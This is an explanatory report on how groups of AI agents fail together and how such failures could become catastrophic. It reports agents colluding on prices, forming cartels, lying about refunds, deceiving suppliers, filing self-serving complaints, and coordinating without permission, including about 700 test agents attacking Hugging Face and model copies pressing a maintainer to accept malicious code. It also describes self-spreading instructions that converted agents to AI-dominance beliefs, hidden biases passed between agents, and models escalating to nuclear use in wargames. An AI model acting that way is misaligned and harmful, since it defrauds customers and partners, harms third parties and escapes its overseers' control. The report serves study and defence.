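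How readily an agent accepts a false report depends partly on its model. In another of Anthropic's experiments, one agent chose between routes using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted an honest report, but nobody warned the agent that any might be false. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. If newer models are generally better at handling false reports, *R* should fall as companies adopt them, unless the agents also gain more contacts.

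### Instructions that spread themselves

A false report spreads because agents find it useful to repeat. An attacker can also write a message with instructions for each agent to pass it on. According to Anderson, researchers have studied such self-spreading instructions since at least 2024, when Lee and Tiwari published work on them. The nearest precedent is the computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, but these instructions spread only if each agent reads and follows them.

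In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how far ideas and goals could spread between agents. In one setting, six agents worked on a programming project while one of them tried to convert the rest to an idea, such as a love of whales or the belief that AI should dominate people. Harmless ideas generally spread better than harmful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted the belief in AI dominance, but Gemini 3 Flash and two other models adopted it.

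Some of the Gemini agents dropped their work and wrote programs to spread the belief. The group went further in only one of 20 trials, when it sent commands to the cloud service that hosted it. Few agents adopted the ideas when the first agent could contact only one other, which had to convert the rest.

A second setting was closer to the open internet. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then remembered only what they had saved in files. Agents that had saved the instructions in their startup file converted the next agent 55 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for agents that had saved them elsewhere. The lower rate was mostly because those agents did not try to pass the instructions on.

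At 55 per cent, an agent has to meet only two others for *R* to exceed 1. But Papadopoulos and colleagues had made it easy for the ideas to spread. Most of the agents had nothing else to do and were connected directly to an agent that was trying to convert them. Agents with tasks often forgot to pass the message on, and agents that believed they were on a social network were more suspicious. The ideas also changed as agents retold them, and some lost their original meaning within ten steps.

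The most effective defence was to add a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions. This gave almost total immunity, even against messages that the researchers had developed to overcome the warning. Warned agents sometimes persuaded the affected agent to delete the instructions. The researchers also could not produce a message that spread by conversation alone in a simulated social network. On Moltbook, a real social network for agents, they found several attempts at such messages, but none was very successful. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

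Like a vaccine, a warning would work less well where each converted agent converts many others. If a share *v* of agents is immune, *R* falls to *R*(1 − *v*), which is below 1 when *v* is above 1 − 1/*R*. For an *R* of 1.2, warning 17 per cent of agents is enough. With 20 contacts and a 55 per cent chance of conversion, *R* is 11, and about 91 per cent of agents need the warning. A company can easily add a one-sentence warning to all its own agents' instructions, but nobody can add it to the instructions of every agent on the internet.

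Papadopoulos and colleagues expect such attacks to become more attractive as companies use more specialised agents, because an attacker might have to go through several agents to reach one with access to payments. Once the instructions had spread widely, the company would have to reset most of the affected agents at the same time, because any it missed could convert the others again. Anderson adds that the spread may have been weak in these experiments partly because it is hard to imitate the ideas that would arise in real groups.

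A bias could also spread more subtly, getting past warnings and filters because no message contains anything suspicious. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) told the first of six agents to love a particular three-digit number. Through a hidden association in the small language model they used, that number makes the model more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The agents passed messages about the number down the chain, and later agents named the lion more often, although no message had mentioned it.

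The bias weakened as it passed from agent to agent. The first agent named the lion about 20 times as often as agents that had discussed random numbers, and the sixth about twice as often. The researchers tested ten animals and found a statistically significant effect on the sixth agent for three of them. A bias that weakens at every step can't spread indefinitely, as it could if it affected each new agent as strongly as the last.

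Weckbecker and colleagues also looked for numbers that would make agents more or less truthful. On average, the choice of number changed the first agent's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions by 1 percentage point, and the third agent's by 0.4. An openly harmful instruction lowered accuracy by about 15 points. The researchers call their effect modest. The associations also differ between models, so the same number would not bias agents running on another model, although those agents might still pass it on.

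### Feedback without a mistake

Feedback can do damage even if no agent fails or accepts a false message. Suppose that whenever a price falls by 1 per cent, trading agents sell enough to lower it by a further *g* per cent. The second fall causes a third, and the total is

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*) per cent,

as long as *g* is below 1. A *g* of 0.5 doubles the original fall, and a *g* of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. If *g* is 1 or more, the price keeps falling until buyers step in, the agents reach their limits or someone halts trading.

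Suppose 20 per cent of traders use AI agents that sell when prices fall, and each 1 per cent fall triggers selling that lowers prices by a further 0.3 per cent. Because each further fall triggers more selling, an initial fall of 1 per cent becomes 1.4 per cent in total. If the effect grows in proportion to the share of traders using these agents, the total fall reaches 10 per cent at a share of 60 per cent. At 70 per cent, each fall triggers a larger one, so the loop has no natural end. A staged release can miss this danger because each agent behaves the same way at every stage.

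Anthropic produced a similar overload in an experiment where agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,000 requests. It made sense for each agent to send frequent requests while the others did the same, but the combined requests overloaded the system.

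Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules. The operator could also limit how often each agent may make requests, which would work even if the agents didn't cooperate. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) note more generally that people design the rules by which agents interact, and can decide whether agents act in turn or all at once and how much each sees of the others' choices. To study herding, where agents converge on the same choices because others have made them, they built a simulated news feed in which they could vary the number of visible likes and the order of the stories separately.

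### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets have used automated trading for decades, and their accidents show how such loops develop outside the laboratory. The best known is the Flash Crash of 2010, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed in a joint report that September.

Prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

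High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts at first but then began to sell. Soon their programs were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but kept only about 200. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, although an earlier sale of that size had taken more than five hours.

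The E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. Many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved so far, which removed buyers from the market. In the wider stock market, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60 per cent away from the shares' values moments earlier, and some shares sold for a penny or less.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by three o'clock most shares had returned to near their earlier prices. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. The exact cause remains in dispute. The exchange questioned how much the fund's program mattered, and a British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market, including on that day.

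### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its software. The Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in an October 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused an old switch, which on the missed server still turned on a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough, so the server kept sending orders when the market opened.

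Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused the same error on those servers.

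Knight stopped the losses by disconnecting the system. Investors put in $400 million within days to keep the firm in business, and a rival bought it the following year. A limit on the firm's total position would have stopped the trading much earlier. US rules already required firms to have controls on their automated orders, and the regulator found that Knight's were inadequate.

Knight's loss began with one faulty server and became a correlated failure when the attempted repair spread the fault to the other seven. In the Flash Crash, by contrast, most of the programs worked as designed, and the harm came from feedback between them.

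### Where the comparison with language-model agents fails

Both cases involved programs that followed fixed rules. A language-model agent ordered to sell might notice that the price makes no sense and check with a person. But agents running on the same model might all stop buying at once, and a loss of buyers made the Flash Crash worse.

A language model also usually decides more slowly than a high-frequency trader, taking seconds or minutes, so people have more time to step in. That extra time disappears if an agent writes a simple program to act for it, as the agents in Anthropic's queue experiment did.

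A stock exchange also has safeguards that are missing from most places where agents interact. It keeps an exact record of every order, can pause the whole market and can cancel trades afterwards. Nobody has that power over thousands of agents that deal with each other by email and through company websites. Share prices also recovered within about 20 minutes in 2010 because the companies behind them had not changed. If agents deleted a database or cancelled a hospital delivery, the damage would take longer to repair.

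However, markets connect their participants unusually tightly. Every trader sees the same price and can react to it at once, while two companies' purchasing agents may never affect each other. The two accidents are therefore good evidence that automated systems can turn a local problem into a large one within minutes, but weaker evidence about agents that do slower and more varied work.

### Warnings from financial authorities

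Financial authorities have worried mainly about correlated failure and feedback. In an April 2025 report, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, warned that if many firms relied on the same few AI models, they could take similar positions and make similar trades in a crisis, amplifying the shock.

The committee also considered more autonomous trading systems. Such a system might learn that it profits from market stress and act to cause it. Systems could also collude or manipulate prices without their managers' intent or knowledge. The committee described these as possibilities to prepare for and did not report that any system had done them.

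The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between major economies, named correlated trading and dependence on a few suppliers as risks in November 2024. In an October 2025 follow-up on how to monitor these risks, it found that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring and lacked comparable data.

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 2 per cent of the AI uses that financial firms reported involved fully autonomous decision-making. That figure predates the growth in agents in 2025 and 2026, so it is a poor guide to current practice. To judge how exposed the financial system is now, regulators would need to know which firms' agents run on the same model, which data they share and how much each can trade before a person has to approve it.

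## How agents come to act together without permission

The Bank of England's committee warned that trading systems might collude without their managers' knowledge. The oldest evidence that software can do this comes from programs that set the prices of ordinary goods. In 2026, agents also formed cartels in a simulated vending business. The same year, agents being tested at OpenAI worked together when the company had meant them to work separately, which Anderson calls unsanctioned coordination.

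### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Suppose two shops sell similar coffee, which costs each of them $4 a bag. A shop sells 22 bags a day, minus two for every dollar of its own price, plus one for every dollar of its rival's price. To keep the example simple, each shop can charge only $10 or $13. Their daily profits are these:

| | Shop B charges $13 | Shop B charges $10 |
|---|---|---|
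| **Shop A charges $13** | A $81, B $81 | A $54, B $90 |
| **Shop A charges $10** | A $90, B $54 | A $72, B $72 |

If the shops competed for only one day, both would charge $10, because the lower price earns a shop more whatever its rival does. If they compete every day, each can use a strategy economists call a grim trigger, charging $13 as long as the other does and dropping to $10 for good after any cut. A shop that cuts its price gains $9 on the first day and loses $9 on every day after that. If it values a dollar tomorrow at δ times a dollar today, the later losses are worth 9δ/(1 − δ) dollars now, so cutting doesn't pay when δ is at least 0.5. Most businesses value tomorrow's dollar far more than that. Customers therefore pay 30 per cent more, even though the shops never communicate.

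The shops can keep the high price only if each can see what the other charges and respond quickly. If a shop takes three days to respond to a cut, its rival earns the extra $9 on each of those days, and δ has to be at least 0.79.

The theory shows that a price of $13 can last, but it doesn't predict that the shops will ever reach that price. They could also charge $10 forever. Researchers have had to run pricing software to find out what it does.

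### From learning programs to language models

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues tested pricing programs that used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out prices and keeps a running estimate of the profit each will bring. Nobody told the programs to collude, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. When a rival cut its price, they cut theirs too, then gradually raised them again over several rounds. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) explains that many economists doubted this would happen in practice because such programs need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them.

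There is less evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations that had adopted pricing software. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software. A tool that simply set better prices should help a station whatever its rivals use, so this pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. We can't tell from it whether the programs had learned to keep prices high or just matched every price cut so fast that cuts were no longer profitable.

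Language models can set prices without any special training. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents compete as sellers for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents could see each other's past prices but couldn't send messages, and nothing in their instructions suggested colluding or avoiding price wars. Fish and colleagues ran the contest 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, one that repeated that profit was the goal and one that mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both sets. They were higher with the first, and the two agents together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have.

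Each agent wrote itself a plan for the next round, and some plans warned against starting a price war. To see whether those warnings affected prices, the researchers went back to early rounds, replaced an agent's plan with one of the warnings and reran the contest. The agent then charged substantially more. But only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the plans mentioned price wars, so the warnings are probably only part of the explanation.

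GPT-4 is an old model, but in a revision of August 2026 Fish and colleagues report that their findings hold for GPT-5.2.

### When high prices break down

Keppo and colleagues tested whether such prices persist when the sellers differ, as they would in a real market. They used agents built on DeepSeek-R1, a publicly downloadable model. They told some agents to maximise long-term profit and others short-term profit, and showed some agents less of their rivals' past prices.

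| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data on its rival's prices, one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

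In the coffee shop example, patience matters because a shop with δ below 0.5 will cut its price, and its rival then has no reason to stay at $13. Differences in model size had almost no effect, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. The result for three sellers is harder to explain, since more competitors should make collusion harder, though those agents did take longer to settle on a price.

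Fish and colleagues found that high prices persisted when the two firms used different pricing agents, so the two papers don't fully agree on how fragile the behaviour is. Its fragility may depend on which differences the researchers introduce.

How a company sets up its agent can also affect whether prices stay high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets with identical products, where the cheapest seller won every customer. Most ordinary learning programs end up pricing near cost in such a market, although those that learn only from their own profits may need millions of rounds. Language-model agents that saw the full record of prices and set a new price each round kept prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price.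 In some markets that mixed the two approaches, one agent set a very high price and the other learned to price just below it, which kept both prices above cost.

A regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss what determines the price. The results also suggest a remedy, since showing agents less information about their rivals' prices tends to lower prices.

Anthropic's study that produced the conflict over programming languages also included a pricing game, in which three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the private channel, they still matched prices to the penny through a public list.

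Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price if they competed as hard as they could. Anthropic doesn't report how far the matched prices were above cost, so the prices alone don't establish collusion. The private conversations are clear evidence of it, and they also suggest that Keppo's result for five sellers, who couldn't talk, is a poor guide to how agents behave when they can.

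Price collusion is among the best documented failures between agents and among the least like a catastrophe. It could still cost buyers a great deal. If prices rose by 22 per cent in a market with $5 billion of yearly sales, and people bought as much as before, they would pay an extra $1.1 billion a year. But each buyer would lose a little at a time, so the harm would not look like an accident, and a regulator who noticed could step in without having to repair anything.

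### Cartels and lies in Vending-Bench Arena

The company Andon Labs tests agents on running a whole business, rather than on the single decision they make in the pricing experiments. In its Vending-Bench, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can write to each other.

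In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked", according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed cartels. Across the three models, Andon Labs saw agents lie about refunds and use their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

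Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 attributes some of this to Opus 4.7's training in business skills and in withstanding hostile agents, which inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other bad behaviour. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8, which behaved better but earned much less. At the highest effort setting, it finished the year with an average of $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the drop to Opus 4.8 being easier to cheat and worse at negotiating.

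Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) supports that explanation but adds other causes. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. It also left its machine half empty and lost track of its own notes. It earned $5,787 at a lower effort setting, where it wrote less and could remember more. The lost training therefore probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

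Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still formed cartels to fix prices, although Anderson writes that the bad behaviours disappeared. The model did this less often than earlier models and did not lie as they had. In one game it checked whether anyone would report it, agreed to a rival's proposal and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. When it refused such offers, it usually seemed to do so because it expected a penalty, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons.

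Later models varied a good deal:

- **Claude Fable 5**, in June, was the only one of three models in the Arena to start a price-fixing scheme. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* adds that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.
- **Claude Opus 5**, in July, proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It broke 11 agreements with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.
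- **Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7**, in September, did not collude in four games, but all three deceived their suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 inventing past prices and GPT-6 Sol keeping goods it hadn't paid for.

One of the July games shows how unstable a cartel can be. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it also cut its price to $2.14. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement. The management accepted complaints throughout the test but never acted on them.

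That inaction makes the July results less informative about a company whose managers or regulators would respond. The models also knew they were in a simulation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* notes that the test doesn't prove Opus 5 would treat real suppliers and customers the same way. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, accepts that the setting is artificial but thinks nobody has yet shown that models distinguish a game from real life as reliably as people do. His company's researchers treat the games as a source of examples, not a firm basis for ranking models.

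The September results count against the simple claim that more capable models collude more, since GPT-6 Sol won three of its four Arena games without a cartel. But four games are too few to show that the collusion has stopped, and Anthropic's models behaved better in May, then worse again in June.

### What a group gains by working together

Collusion matters more if it lets agents do things they couldn't do separately. The best measurement of this so far comes from Anthropic's search for software flaws, in which a coordinated group of agents did about as well as separate agents for the same amount of text processed.

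Anthropic gave 45 agents running on Mythos Preview a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to examine. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 9.9 per million tokens. Independent agents, each searching its own piece of code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about 3.2 per million.

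Most of that threefold advantage came from where the agents looked. The independent agents were told to search only the core of each project, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core, the group found roughly 5 flaws per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because one side found only 21 flaws.

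The comparison also changed two things at once. The 45 agents could talk to each other and search wherever they liked, while the independent agents could do neither. A third group that could search anywhere but not talk would have shown how much difference talking made.

Each search found flaws that the other missed, and only 12 turned up in both. The coordinated agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects such groups to outperform separate searchers in future. So far, the choice of model has mattered more than coordination, since a coordinated group running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

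### What the Hugging Face incident can show

In July 2026, about 1,200 test agents at OpenAI were in contact with one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face, according to an August investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

The incident is the clearest case so far of a large group of agents doing real harm that nobody had asked for. It led OpenAI to pause some of its training, but it provides little direct evidence about commercial products. The agents were taking part in security tests for which OpenAI had switched off its monitoring, and they ran on models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. A customer's agents would normally be monitored and more likely to refuse. But the most capable agents run first in a developer's laboratory, and the company that was attacked had no part in the test.

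It is also unclear how much the group changed its members' behaviour. Anderson reports that some agents cited their peers' conduct as a reason to continue, so bad behaviour may have spread from one agent to the next. But he thinks an agent was unlikely to come across the others unless it was already looking for a way to cheat on its task. The agents may therefore have been misbehaving before they met, and may have used the others' example only as an excuse.

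Suppose 1,000 agents take a test and 500 of them would cheat on their own. If only those 500 look for help, they will find each other, and each can point to 499 others who are also cheating. An investigator who read their reasoning would see agents citing their peers, even if contact had not led any honest agent to cheat.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to run the same test with similar agents that can't contact each other, and compare how many misbehave. They could also introduce a well-behaved agent to the group and see whether it joined in. In July, about 500 of the agents in contact did not join the attack. This suggests that contact alone wasn't enough to draw every agent in, but it is weak evidence because some of them may not have had the chance to join.

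Working as a group probably made the agents more effective. Anderson points out that agents used one another's discoveries, and that some might have failed without them. This supports his expectation that coordination matters more in a real attack than in a search for flaws. But the agents kept to the narrow aim of doing well on their test. Whether such a group could take on larger aims and threaten human control is a separate question.

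In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar case involving another developer's model. Copies of Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate runs of a security test, and the model had pressed a volunteer maintainer of open-source software to accept malicious code. Anderson considers this case less serious than OpenAI's, but together they show that unplanned contact between agents has occurred with models from two developers, in tests run by two organisations.

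Testing one agent at a time might have revealed the cheating in both cases, but not how many other agents would follow or what they could do together.

### Training agents to work in teams

OpenAI thinks its agents' willingness to follow one another came partly from training them as subagents. An agent called the orchestrator divides a large job among the subagents, which follow its instructions. Developers want this because a team can take on jobs too large for one agent.

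If a developer rewards subagents whenever the whole job succeeds, training favours subagents that follow orders without question, because questioning an order takes time and seldom increases the reward. After release, such an agent may receive a message from another agent that has no authority over it. If the message resembles the orders it followed in training, the agent may well comply.

This explanation fits the incident, but so far it is mainly the developer's own view. The best test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without subagent work and see which ones abandon their own tasks when a group asks them to. Anderson suggests an easier check, which is for Anthropic to confirm whether it uses similar training. Its agents also coordinated without permission, and he thinks it probably does. He would find the behaviour less worrying if subagent training explained most of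 it. Otherwise, agents may be learning on their own that recruiting others helps them reach almost any goal.

Subagent training could also make misbehaviour harder to spot. If agents must finish a job within a limit on how much text they produce, they have a reason to shorten their messages to each other, and people may no longer understand those messages.

Other kinds of team training have different drawbacks. If a developer rewards each agent for its own contribution to a shared job, the agents could learn to exaggerate what they did or hide their work from teammates. Training agents to compete may teach them to threaten and exploit each other. Opus 4.7 is the nearest thing to a real example, since training that made it harder to cheat also made it less honest.

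Removing that training made Opus 4.8 an easy target for scammers. Companies want agents that work well with others, resist hostile agents and refuse to join in wrongdoing, but all three depend on how readily an agent goes along with another agent's proposals. A developer therefore can't simply make agents more or less willing to go along.

Cooperation and collusion look the same as they happen, and differ only in whose interests suffer. Two delivery agents that agree to share a van save their customers money, but when two sales agents agree on a price, their customers pay more. The Mythos 5 agents' contest over programming languages had elements of both, because it ended a destructive fight at the expense of two of the three users.

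An agent therefore needs to know whose interests count, but its developer may not be able to teach it this in advance for every situation. Clear rules from the deployer can partly make up for this. Keppo and colleagues found that agents running on another model, GPT-5-mini, responded to an explicit instruction not to collude. Penalties may also help, since Opus 4.8 turned down offers when it expected to be punished.

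Both remedies depend on someone detecting collusion, and agents that only watch each other's prices leave no agreement to find. It may also be impossible to prove that an agent intended to collude, as a court could with a manager. But American competition officials have signalled that companies can't avoid responsibility by blaming their software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who told a conference in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

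## What would have to happen for such failures to become catastrophic

So far, groups of agents have raised prices, wrecked each other's programs and broken into one company's systems. A failure like these would become a catastrophe only if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, did more than $1 billion in damage, or left people permanently without control of something important. To get that far, it would have to go through several more steps without anyone stopping it.

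Agent failures could lead to catastrophe by five main routes: a financial crisis, a breakdown of shared software, a war, a sudden loss of control over a group of agents, and a gradual loss of control over institutions. In the table for each route, a step is "observed" if it has happened outside an experiment, and "conjectured" if people have only argued that it could happen. Some steps have happened through people or ordinary software, which shows that they are possible but not that agents make them more likely.

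### A market fall that becomes a credit crisis

A stock market crash that reverses within the hour isn't a catastrophe, even if shares briefly lose hundreds of billions of dollars in value. Anyone who sells at the bottom loses roughly what the buyer gains. Lenders also usually recalculate the collateral they require only once a day, so few would act on a fall that lasted 20 minutes. For both reasons, the Flash Crash of 2010 did little lasting harm.

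The danger is much greater when prices stay low and investors have borrowed. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of bonds, bought with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of loans, and its lender limits its debt to nine times its own money. If bond prices fall by 5 per cent, the bonds are worth $95 million and the fund's own money falls to $5 million. To get back within the limit, it has to sell $45 million of bonds, almost half of what it holds. If agents run a hundred such funds with the same bonds, the funds all have to sell at once, $4.5 billion in total. If those sales lower the price by another 10 per cent, the funds have none of their own money left, and their lenders bear any further losses.

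British pension funds got into a spiral of this kind in September 2022, though AI agents played no part in it. Many had borrowed against government bonds to buy more of them. When bond prices fell sharply, lenders asked for more collateral, and the funds sold bonds to raise it, which lowered prices again. The Bank of England stopped the spiral by buying £19.3 billion of bonds in just over two weeks.

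Agents could make the first step more likely, because language models often make the same choice when they face the same question. They could also speed up a bank run. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits, and each customer had to decide to withdraw. Personal agents that manage people's savings might move all of that money within minutes of the same news report. The technology companies now offer such agents. *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (von Thun, 2026) warns that these agents could coordinate investments in ways that threaten financial stability, but gives no evidence that any have done so.

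| Step | Evidence | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at many firms take similar positions | Shown only in tests, where models often make the same choice | A variety of models and strategies |
| They sell together and prices fall | Observed with simpler trading programs | Trading halts and position limits |
| Prices stay low and lenders force borrowers to sell | Observed without agents, in 2022 | Less borrowing, more spare cash, purchases by a central bank |
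| Borrowers default, and banks stop lending to or paying one another | Observed without agents, in 2008 | Bank capital, deposit guarantees, emergency loans |
| Agents move money faster than the authorities can respond | Conjectured | Delays on large withdrawals, agreed in advance |

Central banks have broken this chain before, and their tools work whatever started the selling. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 damaged communications in New York, some banks held back payments because they weren't receiving any. The Federal Reserve lent about $46 billion the next day to keep payments moving. Such lending is a strong safeguard when the authorities have a day or two to act, but a weaker one against a run that takes minutes. Regulators who check each firm's agents separately may not anticipate such a run. A summary in ProMarket's *The Role of the State* compares the problem with global finance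 after 2007 and argues that good agents can still produce bad systems. But nobody has shown that agents control enough borrowed money to start such a crisis.

### A bad change in shared software

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to its Falcon software. Falcon has deep access to the computers it protects, so a fault in Falcon can crash the whole computer. The update made Falcon look for a 21st piece of data where there were only 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had a program that was supposed to reject bad files, but a bug in that program let the update through.

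CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft, it had crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and researchers later found signs of disruption at more than 750 American hospitals. Parametrix, a company that insures against computer outages, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, not counting Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

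One component therefore caused losses several times the $1 billion threshold, without any agents or attacker involved. Most of the losses were lost business, which may not count as loss of property under California's law, and nearly all the computers were working again within ten days. The outage shows how much harm a single shared component can do, but it isn't evidence that agents make such mistakes more likely.

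One reason such failures might become catastrophic is that agents now both write and review code. Suppose the agent that writes a program and the agent that reviews it each miss a certain kind of fault in 1 per cent of changes. If their errors are independent, both miss the fault in one change out of 10,000. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, close to what Hossain and colleagues measured among leading models on a different task, both miss it in about one in 200. A company that replaced its human reviewers with agents could therefore lose most of the benefit of review without noticing.

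Agents could also make hostile changes. In 2024, a programmer using the name Jia Tan hid a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, after about two years of helpful work on the project. A Microsoft engineer noticed that logins were taking half a second longer than usual and found the back door before the most widely used versions of Linux had adopted it.

It took Jia Tan two years to win the trust of one project, but a group of agents could work on hundreds of projects at once. The UK's AI Security Institute saw a small example when copies of Mythos 5 pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code. Anderson reports that the copies used accounts that other agents had created on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Maintainers tend to trust a change more when several people support it, and they may not be able to tell that all the supporters are copies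 of one model.

| Step | Evidence | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent writes a faulty or hostile change | Observed, though the hostile attempt came during a security test | Narrow permissions, testing |
| Reviewers accept it | Observed without agents; shared errors between models shown only in tests | Human review, or review by a different kind of model |
| The change reaches thousands of organisations at once | Observed without agents, in July 2024 | Updates released in stages |
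| Hospitals, power or water fail for long enough to kill many people | Conjectured | Manual operation, backups, separate control networks |

The last step to catastrophe is the hardest, because essential services have ways to carry on without their computers. In December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and workers restored it within six hours by operating switches by hand at the substations. Hospitals have more trouble working without computers. In June 2024, criminals disabled the computers of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. The hospitals postponed thousands of appointments, and one later said a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

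For dozens of people to die, the failure would probably have to hit many hospitals at once and last for days, or hit the power supply as well. An accident is unlikely to do that, because engineers start repairing it as soon as they find the cause. Agents that kept attacking during repairs would be more dangerous, but they would need a lasting hostile aim or a person directing them.

### Military escalation

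Armed forces are beginning to use language models to analyse events and draft options. If both sides in a crisis did so, each side's model would react to moves the other's had recommended, and testing one model alone wouldn't show how far the two sides would escalate. Researchers have therefore had models play out crises against each other.

In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had each of five language models run eight invented countries for 14 turns. The countries could do anything from negotiating to launching a nuclear attack. Most of the models escalated, some started arms races, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. The escalation was often sudden and hard to predict.

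In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games in which two nuclear powers confront each other. On each turn, both models announced an intended action and then secretly chose their actual one, which could be different. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the other side. When one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

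A deadline could greatly change a model's behaviour. GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, so a tester who ran only games without a deadline would have thought the model cautious.

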